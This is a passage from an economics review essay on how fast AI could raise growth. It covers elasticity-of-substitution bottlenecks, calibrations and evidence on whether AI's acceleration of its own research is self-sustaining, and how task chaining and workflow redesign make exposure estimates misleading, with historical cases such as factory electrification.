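To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add the equation for new ideas, with $\lambda$ at 1 and $\phi$ at −2. These values imply a return to research of about one third, the same as Trammell and Korinek use. New ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks. This raises output, and a fixed share of output pays for more research.

If automation continues as it has across private business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. Jones and Tonetti estimated a gain of 19 percent in an earlier draft from January 2026.

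The faster scenario assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. In the version that Jones presented in May, growth in this scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040, within the 10 to 15 years in which Moll and Imas consider double-digit growth extremely unlikely. Their conclusion therefore requires automation to spread more slowly than in this scenario, in addition to weak links.

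In Jones and Tonetti's model, if automation follows past trends, income looks the same for about 75 years whether people always do 3 percent of tasks or machines eventually do everything. Growth eventually explodes if machines take over every task, but otherwise falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

Their equations also show how quickly machines would have to take over human work. If capital's share of income is steady and there are no other sources of growth, output per person grows at

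$$g_y = g_{\ell} + \frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

where $g_{\ell}$ is the 0.5 percent a year by which people improve and $x$ is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. As in the model of research by Aghion and colleagues, people become more productive by concentrating on fewer tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, the formula gives the following.

| Growth in output per person | Remaining human tasks automated each year | Time until half of them are gone |
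|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 2.8% | 25 years |
| 10% | 6.7% | 10 years |
| 15% | 10.2% | 7 years |
| 30% | 20.7% | 3 years |

The automation rate has averaged about 1.7 percent in private business since 1950 and 4.2 percent in the computer industry since 1987. Moll and Imas's baseline therefore already assumes faster automation than in the past. For growth of 10 percent, the whole economy, including hospitals, building sites and schools, would have to automate one and a half times as fast as the computer industry did. That would be unprecedented, but past automation relied on machines that each did a narrow range of work. General-purpose AI could spread to new tasks faster because its developers do not have to invent a separate machine for each one.

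### How low is the elasticity?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, the slow tasks that limit growth. How strongly they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which economists cannot observe directly. Jones and Tonetti start from estimates of how easily machines replace workers. One literature review puts the average at 0.3, and two recent studies give ranges of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because these estimates also include firms' ability to automate tasks they had given to workers.

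The effect of AI on output depends heavily on where in this range the elasticity falls. Suppose AI does a third of the economy's work at no cost and the freed workers stay idle. Output rises by 14 percent if the elasticity is 0.25, by 50 percent if it is 0.5, and by 238 percent if it is 0.75. At an elasticity of one, there is no limit. So two economists who agree on everything AI will be able to do can still disagree about whether it will bring a decade of good growth or transform the economy, if one uses 0.3 and the other uses 0.7.

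Jones and Tonetti's best direct evidence is the share of income that goes to computers. That share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent even as computing power became vastly more abundant. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on computers as computers got cheaper.

But the official figures may understate this share. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, explain that when a company rents computing power and AI over the internet, national accounts may record a purchase of services instead of the use of capital. The figures then leave out some of the income from computers, and they leave out more as more firms rent. Their preliminary estimates are still consistent with weak links. The evidence favours an elasticity below one but does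 not establish a precise value, and it comes from a period when no machine could do most kinds of office work.

Jones also points out that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Several of these inventions automated parts of research too. He suggests that they may have kept growth from slowing down, and that AI may do the same. This record is a reason to doubt that an important technology must raise the growth rate. It is much weaker evidence about AI that could do every task a person can, since none of the earlier inventions came close to that.

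### Can automation outrun the slow tasks?

Davidson and colleagues find that growth can explode despite slow tasks if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. This is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's equations, in which faster automation raises the growth rate whatever the elasticity. The two papers differ mainly on the pace of automation, which Jones and Tonetti base on decades of economic data instead of recent AI progress.

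*AI and explosive growth redux*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that yearly growth may exceed 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of useful tasks, while growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with Jones's 19 percent from automating half of the economy's inputs. His number is a one-time rise in the level of output, with everything else fixed, while Epoch's are growth rates from a model in which firms can invest in more AI workers. In the labour-only example, making 30 percent of tasks free doubles output, which means growth of 5 percent a year if it takes 15 years and 26 percent if it takes three.

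Critics also say that appeals to bottlenecks are too vague. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, objects that people cite physical limits or scarce inputs without calculating how much growth those limits would still allow. This criticism was reasonable at the time, and Jones and Tonetti have since answered it for human labour, but the calculation is still largely missing for energy, land and materials.

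It will matter more if the next bottlenecks are not human. The blogger Bayesian Investor argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. He expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. He also points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

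He is right about the data, but the elasticity would still matter. If energy became the scarce input and the elasticity were low, a shortage of energy would hold growth back as much as a shortage of workers. Robots could build more power stations, though, whereas a growing economy cannot quickly produce more adults. Construction times, materials and permits would limit how fast robots could build them, so even without human bottlenecks, growth might be well below what the software alone would allow. His forecast also depends heavily on timing. Jones and Tonetti's list of work that people may keep doing for decades includes rewiring a renovated building and helping a confused patient through the night. If robots can do such jobs cheaply by 2030, historical automation rates will be of little use for forecasting the 2030s.

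## Whether AI's improvement of AI sustains itself and spreads beyond research

Forecasts of cheap, capable robots by 2030 usually assume that AI will do much of the research needed to build them. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues worked out how much each improvement in AI would have to help with the next one for progress to keep speeding up without more researchers or computing power. By their rough estimate, AI did not yet help enough, though its contribution was growing.

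### A loop with three elasticities

Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each of these steps has an elasticity. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if the three multiply to more than one:

$$r \times h \times k > 1$$

Here $r$ is the return to research, the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1 percent. This return already allows for ideas getting harder to find. The response of research effort to AI's capabilities is $h$, and the response of capabilities to better algorithms is $k$. The strength of the loop is the product of all three.

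### The calibration

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150.0, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released seven months later, 158.6. Cunningham and colleagues compared models' scores with the computing power used to train them, and found that 1 percent more computing power goes with about 0.065 more points. They assume that better algorithms help exactly as much as more computing power, which makes $k$ 6.5. One more point therefore takes algorithms that are about 15 percent better, because 1/6.5 is 0.154. (These are logarithmic percentages, like the savings in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios. The ordinary figure is 17 percent.)

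They put $r$ at about 1. Algorithms became roughly three times as efficient each year, while the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments also roughly tripled. At that rate, making algorithms 15 percent better takes 15 percent more research effort. So the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, Anthropic would have had to get 15 percent more research done after switching to the newer model.

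To estimate how much each point raises productivity, they start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies had not yet clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in March 2026 Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 0.087 (9 percent) per point. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. For it to reach one, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

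The 9 percent is an average, and the latest points probably contributed more than the earliest. If the first seven points had contributed nothing and the last nine had produced the whole fourfold gain, the loop would already have reached one. In a note for METR, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

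### How reliable the inputs are

The return to research depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates differ widely. The table shows how each estimate collected by Cunningham and colleagues would change the result, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Research gain needed per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
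| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 |
| 2.5 times (largest models) | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 14% | 0.64 |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

The highest estimate, which implies that AI progress was already sustaining its own acceleration in mid-2026, is hard to reconcile with the index. If algorithms improved tenfold a year and training computing power grew four- to fivefold a year, as it has since 2010, scores would rise by about 25 points a year. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro, they rose by about 15 points a year. If algorithms improved only threefold a year, scores would rise by about 17. This check isn't decisive, because developers have published little about training since 2024, and computing power per model may have grown more slowly than assumed here.

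Research effort may also have grown faster than the calibration assumes. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to coding agents grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. If this greatly increased total effort, each unit of effort produced less than the calibration implies, and the return is below 1.

The capability response, 6.5, may be too high if the larger models in the comparison were also newer and had better algorithms, because some of the apparent effect of computing power would then be the effect of research. Treating the two as interchangeable is also a problem because some algorithms help only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. If progress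 has mostly been of this kind, it would slow once training runs stopped growing. Davidson thinks the effect on the loop is small, because he guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, which is too short a time for scale to change much.

How research effort responds to capabilities is the least certain input. Cunningham and colleagues write that they have "almost no evidence" for it. The fourfold gain is the median answer from 130 people at Anthropic, which says the true figure was probably somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because people struggle to judge such effects accurately. Lines of code are no better a measure. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly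 overstates the productivity gain.

The survey also asked about people's own output, but their labour is just one input into research. If labour and computing power matter equally, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, and the strength of the loop falls from 0.56 to 0.28.

Company spending provides another way to estimate $h$. As in Hulten's theorem, an input's share of spending shows how much it matters, provided the company spends its budget well. Here, $h$ equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI, multiplied by a number that compares better AI with more copies of it. Cunningham and colleagues put that number at 0.15 to 0.3, based on a 2023 study. At 0.3, running AI would have to take up about half of all research spending for the loop to reach one, and at 0.15 even the entire budget would fall just short. No company has published the share, and the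 2023 study predates AI that reasons at length before answering, so this estimate is no firmer than the first, but it does suggest that 0.56 may be too high.

### Experiments need computing power

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and AI that produces ideas ten times as fast does not produce ten times as many chips. How much this limits research depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. The table shows how much faster research would go with a fixed number of chips, if labour and computing power mattered equally at the start.

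| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times as much labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who both worked on the recursive self-improvement paper, tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments must grow with the models they are meant to improve. If they do, the same chips run fewer useful experiments each year, and computing power becomes a bottleneck much sooner.

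OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026 for security reasons, and that the computing power used for reinforcement learning on that class of model fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers moved chips to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. They evidently had other experiments ready to run, which is some indirect evidence that chips rather than ideas were scarce. OpenAI also reports that experiments per researcher reached a record that month, but its supply of computing power had grown too, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from AI.

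### Tasks that AI cannot do

Human judgement may be another bottleneck. As Benjamin Jones argues, AI's effect on research depends on how much the remaining human tasks slow progress. Suppose choosing what to work on took 5 percent of a researcher's time before AI, and AI now does everything else instantly. The researcher can then complete at most 20 times as many projects. If choosing took 25 percent of the time, the limit is four times as many.

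By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work, but very little of what they wrote was high-level planning. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these measures of activity.

Anthropic's evidence suggests that the human part in AI research is shrinking. Anthropic showed Claude models 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive turn, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for the best model of April 2026. The increase over five months is more informative than either percentage, because Anthropic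 chose moments when people had gone wrong. For the same reason, the results do not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. Two human researchers recovered 23 percent in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

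Anthropic argues that AI advances mostly by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and only rarely through great insights, and that Claude does this work well. This is a good reply to the objection that AI needs original ideas to speed up research. But it doesn't remove Jones's limit, because a person or an AI still has to choose among a growing number of possible experiments.

AI may also improve some parts of its own training much faster than others. In May 2025, Claude could make a small training program run about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 it could make it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. Speed is easy to check, so AI can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to check whether a new model design will still be better at 100 times the scale. If training consists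 of two processes that cost the same and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost only halves, and progress slows again unless AI can also improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary speedup a growth spurt.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published a more direct measurement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. For the assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

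Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. The acceleration surprised many forecasters. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

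A doubled pace does not show that the loop has reached one. Suppose hiring and computing power keep growing as before, and the loop has a strength of $b$. Each unit of progress from those outside inputs then brings another $b$ units, then $b^2$, and so on, so

$$\frac{\text{pace with AI's help}}{\text{pace without it}} = \frac{1}{1-b}$$

A lasting doubling requires a feedback loop with a strength of only 0.5. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration implies a strength of 0.47, and its confidence interval implies a range of 0.33 to 0.64. Counting only the 80 percent of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI gives 0.42. These figures are close to the 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, but they do not depend on what staff said about their own productivity.

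The comparison assumes that AI contributed little before October 2025 and that progress has settled at its new pace. If the pace is still rising, the loop is stronger than 0.5, and if the loop is above one, the pace will never settle. METR's assessment is therefore relevant to the calibration, but it will take another year or so of data to distinguish a loop of 0.5 from a stronger one in which the pace has doubled and is still rising.

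Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, expects the acceleration to compound in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She reasons that if better algorithms alone doubled the pace of AI progress, algorithms must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before. If labour and computing power matter equally in finding better algorithms, researchers must be getting 4 to 9 times as much done. After allowing for the easiest ideas having already been found, she estimates about 10 times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

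If both figures are roughly right, the surveys may be less exaggerated than their critics suspect, but the strength of the loop is still well below one. With labour given a weight of one half, a twelvefold gain raises research effort about 3.5 times. By then Anthropic's models were more than 16 points beyond Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average strength of the loop was at most 0.50.

The main rival explanation is that Anthropic caught up with OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores also started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Coding agents were not good enough then to explain that. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit a year later. If AI research assistants were the cause, one might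 expect OpenAI's scores to have sped up a second time.

METR's figures partly support this. When it included models from all developers, the speed-up was 1.4 times instead of 1.9, which implies a loop of only 0.29. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. But its staff, who saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Their judgement deserves some weight, although outsiders can't check it.

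In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson examines each step of the loop. He now thinks that more capable AI adds much more research labour than he used to believe, but he has changed his mind less about how much computing power limits progress. Growth in training computing power did not speed up at Anthropic, so the doubling counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour hardly helps, but does not rule out a limit at several times today's pace. He concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way".

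### What falling pretraining loss shows

Later in November, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted trend lines to 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

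The sevenfold figure is weak evidence of the loop's strength. The trend lines plot loss against release dates, so they do not separate better algorithms from larger training runs, or AI's contribution from that of OpenAI's staff. The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI solved the problems, it could also use computing power that it had been unable to put into larger training runs. On this account, the break in the trend came from a backlog of human research and unused chips, and AI need not have caused any of it.

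Loss also measures something different from the index in the calibration. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Jared Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also stresses there that loss leaves this stage out. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models anyone can download, scores rise about half as fast as the overall trend even when loss does not improve.

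The Epoch index did not show the break in trend seen in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR researchers hypothesized in December that the mismatch might arise because models differ in how well they use long outputs.

To connect the loss data to the calibration, OpenAI would have to publish the computing power used for each model and some measure of how much AI contributed to the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for both. Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If that happened while computing power grew no faster than before, it would be much better evidence of a strong loop than the 2026 break.

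### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even a feedback loop with a strength well above one might raise GDP only a little. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help AI research and other easily checked work, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. Only the narrow ones appear in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. To find better algorithms, AI has to write code, run experiments and read the results, but it does not have to calm an angry customer or manage a building site.

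Broad capabilities accelerate only if better algorithms keep improving them too. The condition is

$$\mathcal{E} + \eta > 1$$

When algorithms are 1 percent better, $\mathcal{E}$ is the percentage by which their yearly improvement rises, including AI's own contribution, and $\eta$ is the percentage change in how strongly better algorithms raise broad capabilities. If $\mathcal{E}$ is 1.2 and $\eta$ is zero, progress in both algorithms and broad capabilities accelerates. If $\eta$ is −0.3 instead, the sum is 0.9, so algorithms improve faster and faster while progress in broad capabilities slows.

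AI may improve more slowly at hard-to-learn tasks because it has no clear record of success to imitate. Good data on such work are scarce, and better algorithms for writing code do not create more. Acemoglu gives the same reason for expecting smaller savings from using AI on these tasks.

Almost all the evidence for acceleration concerns narrow capabilities. METR's estimate that the pace has doubled applies to well-specified tasks, and the Epoch index consists of benchmarks, which need answers that can be scored. Neither shows that AI is getting better twice as fast at the messy work that makes up much of a modern economy. The argument against static estimates is weakest here, because exposure across the economy depends on broad capabilities. If AI became perfect at software and no better at anything else, Jones's calculation for free software would put the direct gain at only about 2 percent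 of income.

A narrow acceleration could also pay for itself without a large effect on GDP. AI companies need money for chips, and they can earn much of it by selling coding tools. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the economic loop in Davidson and colleagues' network model also applies to a single company, with revenue in place of GDP. If the loop through algorithms has a strength of 0.56, the loops through revenue would have to add 0.44 for acceleration to sustain itself. Nobody has estimated the strength of these revenue loops yet. Companies also learn from one another, so the industry's loop may be stronger than that of any one company.

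Progress in AI research may spread to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system working on benchmarks might discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples or keep learning while in use. Either would help most where data are scarce. AI research also includes some loosely defined work, such as deciding which results to trust, and AI that learned to do this well could probably use the same skill elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues still consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term.

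For a ten-year forecast, whether progress spreads beyond research matters more than whether the loop exceeds one. Acemoglu's forecast runs to about 2034. If AI's broad capabilities improved at twice their old pace from the end of 2026, firms would have the AI otherwise expected at the end of 2034 by the end of 2030. A loop of 0.5 would be enough to double the pace. If the faster progress stayed within software and mathematics, even a loop of 1.2 might add little outside those fields to the 20 percent of tasks that Acemoglu counts as exposed to AI.

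## Whether work is reorganised so that today's task lists mislead

Acemoglu's 20 percent, like most estimates of exposure, comes from a list of tasks that people did before they had AI. Eloundou and colleagues, whose ratings he used, asked whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reports their finding that 80 percent of US workers have jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks are exposed. Their list comes from O\*NET, a US government database that does not record the order in which people do their tasks. The ratings therefore describe AI helping with one task at a time while the rest of the job stays the same.

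A list of today's tasks can go out of date in three ways. Firms can merge steps, so that a clerk checks one finished decision instead of three drafts. New tasks can appear, such as supervising AI agents. Spending can also shift between tasks, for instance if contracts become cheap to draft and clients spend more of their money on negotiation.

### One check or three

Suppose a clerk at the insurance office summarises each claim, compares it with the policy and writes the decision. Each step takes her 10 minutes, so a claim takes 30. AI can do any of the steps almost instantly, but she needs 8 minutes each time she checks its output. If she checks after every step, a claim takes 24 minutes even when the AI never makes a mistake, and she saves 20 percent of her time. If she lets the AI do all three steps and checks only the final decision, a claim takes 8 minutes and she saves 73 percent.

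Now suppose the AI gets each step right with probability $p$, and that when a check fails, the clerk redoes by hand everything the check covered. The expected time in minutes is

$$3\,[\,8 + 10(1-p)\,] \quad \text{with three checks}, \qquad 8 + 30(1-p^3) \quad \text{with one.}$$

| Reliability of each step | Check every step | One check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 minutes (20% saved) | 8 minutes (73% saved) |
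| 90% | 27 minutes (10% saved) | 16 minutes (46% saved) |
| 70% | 33 minutes (10% lost) | 28 minutes (8% saved) |

At 70 percent reliability, a researcher who tested the steps one at a time would conclude that AI wastes time on all three, but the office could save 8 percent by restructuring. Using AI saves time only above 80 percent reliability if the office checks every step, but above 64 percent if it makes a single check. If reliability rises from 70 to 90 percent, an office with the old routine goes from not using AI to saving 10 percent, and a restructured office goes from saving 8 percent to saving 46 percent. A model with a fixed task list captures only the smaller improvement.

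At 90 percent reliability, though, the single check loses its advantage over three checks if it takes more than about 19 minutes. It also has to catch early mistakes, which may be difficult because a decision letter can read well even if the AI misunderstood the claim.

### Chains of tasks

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, build a theory of automation on the same mechanism. They treat production as a sequence of steps and define a chain as a run of consecutive steps that AI does before a person checks the last one. After a failed check, the AI tries the whole chain again. The expected human time is therefore

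$$\frac{t}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs to check the last step and each $q$ is the probability that the AI gets a step right. For the insurance claim at 90 percent reliability, this gives 8/0.729, or 11 minutes.

In this model, a firm may give AI a step that a person does better. In one example, the middle step of three takes a person 6 minutes, and AI gets it right only 30 percent of the time. The step before it takes a person 25 minutes. AI almost always gets that step right, but checking it on its own would also take 25 minutes. If each step goes to whoever can do it in less time, the total is 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three, with one short check at the end, the total is 15.6 minutes. The example favours AI, which needs about four attempts on average, because the model adds no time for those attempts and assumes that each is as likely to succeed as the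 first. An AI that has misunderstood a step once may well misunderstand it again.

The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues compare two workflows made of the same four steps, two of which AI does fairly well. If those two steps alternate with the hard ones, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28 minutes. If they are next to each other, AI does both and the work takes about 24 minutes. Both workflows would score the same on an exposure list.

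Chains also make the gains from better AI uneven. In another of their examples, a job takes 14 minutes by hand. As AI quality rises from 0.5 to 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect, the time falls to about 10 minutes. It then becomes worthwhile for the firm to chain the two steps, and the last 0.08 of improvement cuts the time to 4 minutes. An economist who extrapolated from the gains up to 0.92 would greatly underestimate this final drop.

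To test the theory, they used records of which occupational tasks people had given to Claude. After they allowed for differences between kinds of work, a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if a neighbouring task was. That is a sizeable difference, since AI did only 13 percent of tasks overall. But O\*NET doesn't give the order of tasks, so a language model had to order them. They also studied 525 business processes with steps that practitioners had documented in order. Firms used AI for a smaller share of the work when the exposed steps were more scattered. Across occupations, they found no clear effect of scattering.

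These are correlations. The average run of AI tasks in an occupation was only 1.45 tasks long, so long chains were evidently still rare at the time of the data.

Demirer and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, many such firms add up to a standard production function for the whole economy, with an elasticity of substitution below one. Chains are therefore compatible with the aggregate models that economists already use. But the parameters of those models depend on how work is arranged, and nobody can infer that arrangement from national statistics.

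### When one task affects the value of another

Automating one task can also change others when no steps are merged. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job in which the qualities of all the tasks multiply, so doing one task badly lowers the value of the rest. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, she can spend longer on the others.

Suppose a worker has nine hours for three tasks, the quality of each equals the hours she spends on it, and the value of her work is the three qualities multiplied together. If she splits her time evenly, that value is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. A machine then takes over one task at a quality of 1.5, half as good as hers. She now has 4.5 hours for each of the other two, so the value of the work rises to 4.5 × 4.5 × 1.5, or 30.4. Judging the machine only on the task it took over would miss this gain of 12.5 percent.

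Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may have to adopt several tools together, even if each tool improves smoothly. They also argue that exposure indices overstate how much work people will lose, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. This result is theoretical, and the size of the effect depends on how much the remaining work improves when people have more time for it. Doubling the time per patient might help a radiologist diagnose better, but a cashier would probably add little with twice as long per customer.

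AI can also change who does a task. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) models AI as a tool that widens the range of tasks workers can do with their existing skills. Workers then move between tasks in response to wages. Productivity depends especially on tasks that few people can do, because these become bottlenecks. If a hospital's patients wait days for a scan, a tool that lets nurses perform simple scans could speed up the whole hospital, while an equally capable tool for its well-staffed reception might make little difference. An exposure score does not show whether a tool relieves a shortage of this kind.

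### Redesigning the whole system

Goldfarb calls AI that replaces one human task in an existing workflow a "point solution". In IET's *The AI revolution may take longer than you think*, he argues that larger benefits come from system solutions, in which AI makes a new workflow possible. Bresnahan (2021) points out in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* that AI for matching consumers with products was already earning hundreds of billions of dollars without replacing people at particular tasks. Machines can instead replace human work at the level of a whole system. For example, an online shop can take customers from a physical one even though no machine does the shop assistant's job.

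Bresnahan expects AI to spread first in modular organisations, where one part can change without disrupting the others. Amazon, for example, could improve its product recommendations without rebuilding its warehouses. In *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021) turn this idea into a model of a retailer that decides what to recommend and what to stock.

Without AI, the retailer recommends its bestseller to everyone and stocks it. Suppose this is the right product for half of its customers. AI identifies the right product for each customer, but the stockroom keeps ordering the bestseller unless someone tells it about the new recommendations. In a modular shop, suppose a right recommendation is worth 3 and having the recommended item in stock is worth 1. In a tightly linked shop, suppose a sale is worth 6, but only if the recommendation is right and the item is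 in stock. With these invented values, the model gives the following average value per customer.

| Type of shop | No AI | AI alone | AI and communication with the stockroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Tightly linked | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The tightly linked shop gains nothing from AI alone, but doubles its value if it also changes how it works. A study that measured only the effect of adding AI would show the modular shop benefiting more, even though the tightly linked shop has more to gain.

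### Electricity in factories

The standard historical example of system-wide redesign is the electrification of factories. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. According to History News Network, there was still little sign in 1900 that electricity had made business more efficient. Steam-powered factories were stacked on several floors around one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts that all ran at the same speed. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the rest of the system.

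Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces how factories replaced shafts and belts with separate motors on individual machines between 1880 and 1930. He found that electricity saved energy and, more importantly, let factories produce more with the same capital and labour. An economist in 1900 who estimated the gain by multiplying the saving on power by power's share of costs would have missed most of it.

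The productivity gain from electric power took decades to appear. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. They attribute the acceleration to new factories built around electric power. Paul David explains, in a passage quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, that it had not been profitable to replace older factories that still worked.

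*Powering Up productivity* challenges part of this account. It uses data on US industries and counties from 1890 to 1940 to compare places closer to early hydroelectric plants with places further away. Labour productivity rose quickly where electricity arrived, and firms soon reorganised. This is compatible with the national delay if most of that delay came from factories that had not yet electrified. In that case, restructuring may be fairly fast once a firm has a reason to do it.

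Telephone exchanges are a less encouraging precedent. Inventors developed mechanical call switching in the 1880s, so connecting a call would have ranked high on any list of automatable tasks. But the US telephone company AT&T did not start to replace its operators until the late 1910s, and it took decades to finish. In *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2022) attribute the slow pace to the operators' links with nearly every other part of the business. Operators had once made up more than half of the company's workforce.

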